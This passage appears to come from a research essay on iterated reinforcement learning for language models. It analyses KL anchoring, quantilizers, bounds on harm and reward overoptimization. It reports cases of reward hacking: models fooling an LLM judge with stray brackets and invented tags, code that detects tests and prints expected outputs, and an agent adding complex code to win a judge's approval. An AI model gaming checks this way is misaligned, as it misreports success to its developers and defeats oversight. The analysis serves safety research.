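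Zhang and Ba, citing 2025 work by Yue and colleagues, write that pass@k commonly collapses at large k in reinforcement learning for reasoning. If a trained model scores below its base model on its training questions, exact tilting can't be the cause, and the likely causes are finite samples and imperfect fitting. On new questions, poor transfer between problems could also be a cause. In Zhang and Ba's mathematics runs, the moving reference gave higher pass@1 and pass@16 than GRPO's fixed reference, so moving the reference doesn't necessarily make a model less varied in practice.

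According to Shu and colleagues, the dispute over pass@k is about whether training creates new reasoning or concentrates probability on solutions the model could already reach. Under the formula, training can only concentrate probability on such solutions, but a real network that applies what it learned on one problem to another may solve problems that its base model practically never would.

Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's choices are, is harder to interpret, because a fall in entropy alone isn't enough to tell how much tilt a loop has accumulated. In the search experiments, Zhang and Ba compared two directions of the KL penalty with the same kind of moving reference. Penalising KL(reference‖policy) kept entropy higher for most of training than penalising KL(policy‖reference), and average accuracy was also higher, at 42.3% against 36.4%. The run with higher accuracy also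 used half the learning rate, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

### Measuring the accumulated tilt

Future trials could measure the tilt from the slope of the log density ratio against reward, as described earlier, rather than infer it from β. The responses used for this measurement should come from both the base and trained models, because either alone may produce too narrow a range of rewards.

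Averages over the same samples give a second estimate. On the exact curve, averaging the log density ratio over the trained model's responses and subtracting its average over the base model's responses gives

KL(π‖π0) + KL(π0‖π) = a · (average reward under π − average reward under π0)

After five exact rounds of the A, B, C example, the two divergences are 1.98 and 2.27, and the average reward has risen by 0.85. Dividing the sum of the divergences by this rise gives the expected tilt of 5.

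With a pass-or-fail reward, this estimate is never lower than the one from the odds of passing. Any excess comes from changes within the passing responses or within the failing ones, which the reward can't explain. Suppose the pass rate rises from 20% to 80%, while geometric solutions fall from 1 in 16 correct answers to 1 in 1,000. The odds give a tilt of 2.77 and the divergences give 2.92. For responses thousands of tokens long, small style changes can add up to a much larger excess, so the odds are the better measure of tilt and the excess can be used to measure drift.

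Figures from Xiong and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the tilt in a real loop. The share of correct solutions among their samples rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the third, after two rounds of training. That is a log-odds gain of 1.27, whereas two exact rounds at their coefficient of 0.1 would give a tilt of 20. Pooling easy and hard problems lowers the estimate, and a third of the later samples came from an older model, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Each round probably stopped far short of its optimum, so the nominal tilts in the table above greatly overstate how far the policies moved.

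Prompts with intermediate pass rates give the most reliable estimates. At a pass rate of 50%, 64 responses give a standard error of 0.25 for the log-odds, but at 1%, more than half of such batches contain no correct answer. Developers could repeat the measurement each time they replace the reference. If the tilt grows by a similar amount each time, the loop is compounding, and if it levels off near 1/β, the base policy still anchors it. Researchers could then compare fixed and moving references at the same measured tilt, so that a difference in true reward could not come from one loop having optimized the reward more strongly.

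## What the lost base-model mass costs when the reward is flawed

A base policy trained mostly on human writing gives many harmful responses very low probabilities. If the reward mistakenly favors such a response, training makes it more likely, but exact training can raise its probability only as far as the density ratio allows. Staying near the base policy can therefore be a safety measure even when nobody knows in advance which responses are harmful.

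### A limit on expected cost

Let h(y) be the harm done by response y, measured so that it is never negative. The expected harm under a trained policy π is

Σ π(y)·h(y) = Σ π0(y) · [π(y)/π0(y)] · h(y) ≤ D · Σ π0(y)·h(y)

where D is the largest density ratio of any response. Replacing each ratio with D can only increase a term, because h is never negative. Expected harm under π is thus at most D times expected harm under the base policy.

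As shown earlier, D is at most exp(reward range/β) after one exact round and exp(k·reward range/β) after k rounds.

In the running example, suppose C is an exploit that does one unit of harm and the other responses do none. The base policy's expected harm is 0.0001. After one round at β = 1, the upper limit on expected harm is 0.00045, close to the actual value of 0.00038. After five rounds, the limit is 0.18 and the actual value is 0.011. After ten, the limit is 327, which is useless because no response does more than one unit of harm.

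The limit is loose partly because it omits the division by Z. If p is the base policy's probability of a top-scoring response, Z is at least p·exp(a·r*), where a is the tilt and r* is the highest reward. The density ratio therefore never exceeds 1/p, regardless of the number of rounds. In the example, 1/p is 10,000, which is high enough for C's probability to approach 1. The limit is also loose for harmful responses with low rewards, since training makes those rarer.

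The limit gives no protection against harms that the base policy already produces often. If 5% of a base model's programs contain a security hole, a density ratio of 20 is enough for every program from the trained model to contain one. For very rare harms, developers can't easily measure the base rate. If a harm appears in none of 10,000 base responses, its probability under the base policy is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. With the reward range of the running example, one round at β = 1 keeps the probability below 0.13%, but five rounds guarantee only that it is below 54%.

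### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) applies this kind of limit to the choice of action. It ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by estimated value, then picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, picking from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as picking from the whole base distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is 100.

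*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that this is the best possible guarantee when all we know about the hidden cost is a limit on its average under the base distribution. Any other strategy with the same largest density ratio does no better than the quantilizer under at least one cost function that satisfies that limit.

One exact round at β = 1 makes C 3.82 times as likely and gives B, the sound solution, 23% of the time. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio keeps the top 26% of base responses. It makes C exactly as likely as the exponential round does, but gives B 38% of the time. Exponential weighting spends some of its allowance on distinguishing C from B, whereas the quantilizer treats everything above its cutoff alike. (Exponential weighting has a different advantage, which is the smallest KL divergence for a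 given average reward.)

Repeating the selection removes the guarantee. If each round keeps the best tenth of the current policy's responses, the factor after k rounds is 10ᵏ, or (1/q)ᵏ if each round keeps the best fraction q. C's share in the example rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and, in the fourth round, 100%. Repeated best-of-n also compounds, and its factor is nᵏ.

The same multiplication can occur within a single task. An agent that makes 20 choices in a row, each from the top tenth, can make some sequences of choices 10²⁰ times as likely as they are under the base model. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

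Carey also shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, a few actions that are much better than their scores suggest could offset terrible ones in the base average, and selection might keep only the terrible ones. No strategy except copying the base distribution has any guarantee without the limit.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by training models to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, which is much like filtered fine-tuning. In all three tasks, the quantilizers beat agents that maximised the flawed score. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, and the theory gave its guarantee for a different one.

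*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, questions this trust in the base distribution, arguing that selection adds little when the base is itself a generative model. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples takes a lot of compute and supplies only about ten bits of selection, while moving the output away from what made the base seem safe. A commenter suggests training the model on its own outputs, so that its answers gradually improve and each round needs only mild selection. This is effectively a moving reference. The essay's author replies that a gradual path from an ordinary human's answers to those of a dangerous model seems quite possible. The mathematics supports this worry, because the factors from many mild steps multiply to the same total as one strong step.

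### The running example with a flawed reward

We can measure the effect on quality by assigning each response in the example a true value, its worth to the developers. A failed attempt is worth 0, a sound solution 1 and the exploit −1. The proxy rewards are still 0, 1 and 1.5. Exact rounds at β = 1 then give these averages.

| Round | Proxy reward | True value | Actual rise in C's probability | Limit from the reward range |
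|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 3.8 times | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 114 times | 1,808 times |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 193 times | 8,103 times |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 1,293 times | 3.3 million times |
| 14 | 1.26 | −0.05 | 5,233 times | 1.3 billion times |
| 20 | 1.48 | −0.91 | 9,566 times | 11 trillion times |

The flawed reward works well for six rounds because it ranks A and B correctly. Once A has nearly disappeared, the only difference left to reinforce is between B and C, which the reward ranks in the wrong order. True value peaks in round 6 and is below its pre-training level by round 14. Proxy reward rises throughout, so developers who watch only proxy reward have no reason to stop training.

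A fixed reference doesn't prevent this by itself. Reweighting the base policy once at β = 1/20 gives the same policy as round 20, with the same true value of −0.91. The best single reweighting has β near 1/6. Even when the loop is anchored to the base policy and its tilt settles at 10, it ends past the peak, at a true value of 0.74. But with the anchor, running the loop for longer can't make the result much worse.

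Another remedy, besides stopping at the right time, is to select the top tenth of base responses once. This gives a true value of 0.998, higher than any point on the exponential curve, because it removes every failed attempt while making C only ten times as likely. But it depends on choosing the right cutoff, since selecting the top 0.01% would return only exploits.

### Overoptimization in experiments

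Researchers call this rise and fall overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They optimised policies against smaller reward models trained on its labels and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

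gold score = d · (g − m·log d)

where g and m are positive constants. The score peaks where log d = g/m − 1 and then falls. Larger proxy models had a smaller m, so their scores peaked later and higher. For a given proxy, a larger policy scored higher from the start but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

The earlier finding that a KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping training sooner also comes from Gao and colleagues, who warn that it may depend heavily on their settings.

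Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, where true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the gain in true reward is at most

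σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2fM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence from the base policy, M is the number of comparisons, and f is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base policy can't raise the limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons extends the useful range of K by only about 2.3.

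The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with √log M, both for best-of-n and for exponential reweighting of a fixed pool of base-model responses. That 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40%. If the reward model stays unchanged, the divergence in moving-prior iteration at first grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, so a few extra rounds can cancel the gain from a much larger dataset. The experiments didn't train any policies, so they test the target distributions rather than whole training loops.

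### Which errors do the damage

Some reward errors are harmless to an exact policy. Suppose the proxy reward is the true value v plus an error x that is independent of v under the base policy. Then

exp( a·(v + x) ) = exp(a·v) · exp(a·x)

and the two factors reweight v and x separately. The policy's distribution of true values is the same as if the reward had been perfect. Selecting for lucky errors adds to the KL divergence and inflates the proxy reward, but true value still rises with every round.

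Gao and colleagues use a related calculation to show that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain a falling gold score. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then apply the rule to answers that are far too long. The error in C's reward is of this kind, since the reward is accurate for the common responses and wrong for the rare one.

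The separation above also requires the average of exp(a·x) to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when it isn't. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and the one-shot target does not exist. The paper proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy in KL divergence.

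Suppose a base response's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises the share of responses scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gains more than 10 in average reward, at a divergence of about 0.15 from the base model. Raising the share scoring above a million to one in 100,000 also gains more than 10, at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the extreme scores are errors, the average true value hardly changes, because nearly all the policy's other responses are unchanged, yet the average proxy reward still rises by more than 10.

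KL divergence allows this because it limits the average log density ratio, not the largest one. A policy with a divergence of 1 nat from the base can produce a response 9.5% of the time even if the base produces it only once in a million samples. The bound derived above avoids this problem by assuming that rewards have a finite range.

Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, a very small gain for a divergence of about 13. They couldn't search all possible texts, and they note that future rewards, such as an agent's trading profits, may well be heavy-tailed.

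Clipping the reward to a fixed range guarantees that the target exists, but a trading agent with clipped rewards would treat a large loss and a ruinous one alike. A bounded reward also doesn't prevent overoptimization. In the running example, rewards never exceed 1.5, yet C still takes over. Kwa and colleagues suspect that light-tailed errors cause overoptimization in practice because the errors depend on true quality. For instance, if errors are large only for mediocre responses, strong selection picks mediocre responses whose scores are too high.

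### When the reward is a sound checker

The discussion so far treats the loss of base-model probability as a risk, but if the reward is right, most of what disappears is wrong answers. If C were an elegant solution that deserved its score of 1.5, stopping at round 6 would leave the average true value at 0.99, compared with 1.48 at round 20. In this case, developers who anchor a model to its base policy give up improvement to guard against a reward error that doesn't exist.

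Ackermann and colleagues compared the two situations by training small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. They scored correctness either with fixed rules or with a language-model judge that was given the right answer. The table gives the models' accuracy on test questions.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
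| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When rules set the reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference. When the judge set the reward and there was no penalty, the larger model ended far below where it began. Models fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the gradient penalty, which doesn't tie the model to its base, worked better in every row of the table.

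A more accurate grader also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with two automatic graders. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference models 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. The policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the last checkpoint. Even so, 15–28% of the credit that the stronger grader newly awarded during training was mistaken, though that share didn't rise as training went on.

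The damage also depends on the kind of error in the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task whose exact reward a program could compute, so the researchers could compare it with deliberately degraded versions for every response. In every replication, training on one over-generous version led to a lower true reward than training on the exact one. A second over-generous version did more damage. Exact checking also had a drawback, since rewards based only on the final outcome stopped distinguishing between responses within a few steps. The experiments cover a single task and models with 4 billion parameters.

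That drawback offers some protection when the checker misses something. With a pass-or-fail reward, every passing response ties for the top score, so the 1/p ceiling derived earlier applies, where p is the base policy's pass rate. If the base policy passes 20% of the time, any harm the checker can't see becomes at most five times as common, no matter how many exact rounds are run. A graded reward may have a single top response, in which case p can be tiny and the ceiling very high.

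On hard problems, the upper limit on cheating is high even with a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose a base model writes a genuine solution to a programming problem 0.1% of the time, and 0.4% of the time writes code that detects the tests and prints the expected output. If both pass, exact training produces a model that cheats 80% of the time, and a single fully fitted round of filtering is enough to cause this. Moving the reference is therefore safe only to the extent that the checker is sound on problems the base model rarely solves.

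### Renewing the reward between rounds

Developers who can't write a sound checker can correct the reward as the policy changes, because training makes the reward's mistakes common enough to find. In the running example, inspecting 200 responses from the base policy gives only a 2% chance of seeing the exploit. After five rounds, the chance is 90%, and the average true value is still 0.92.

If the developers then correct the scores to match the true values, the odds of C against B fall by a factor of e², about 7.4, in each further round. By round 10 the average true value is above 0.999, compared with 0.74 under the old reward. This correction works only if people recognise the exploit. If the reward model overrates an answer because its human labellers also overrate it, the answer will keep its high score.

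*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for AI agents, reports that during reinforcement learning an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led the language model judging them to approve wrong answers. The developers added a check on output style, which prevented further exploitation in follow-up experiments.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much renewal helps. If developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

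k · (d/k) · ( g − m·log(d/k) ) = d · ( g − m·log d + m·log k )

Renewal therefore adds m·d·log k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from five to ten. The calculation assumes that g and m stay the same and that the square root of the KL divergence adds up across stages. The second assumption is reasonable early in moving-prior iteration, given how the divergence grows there.

Wolf and colleagues found similar diminishing returns in their repeated-training experiments. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. Using new preference data and restarting from the original model in each round narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

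The timing of a correction matters more with a moving reference, because new rounds have to outweigh the old errors. With a fixed reference, those errors disappear once training reaches the new target. Recovery with a moving reference can still be quick. In the example, if the developers correct the reward after round 14, when C makes up 52% of responses, three exact rounds reduce its share to 0.3%.

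But those rounds need samples of B. If the correction comes after round 40, B appears about once in 486,000 responses, so a real batch would almost certainly contain none and the new reward would have nothing better to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues saw comparable failures to recover. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. In that situation, developers need a saved copy of the base policy or an early checkpoint so they can restart from it with the corrected reward.
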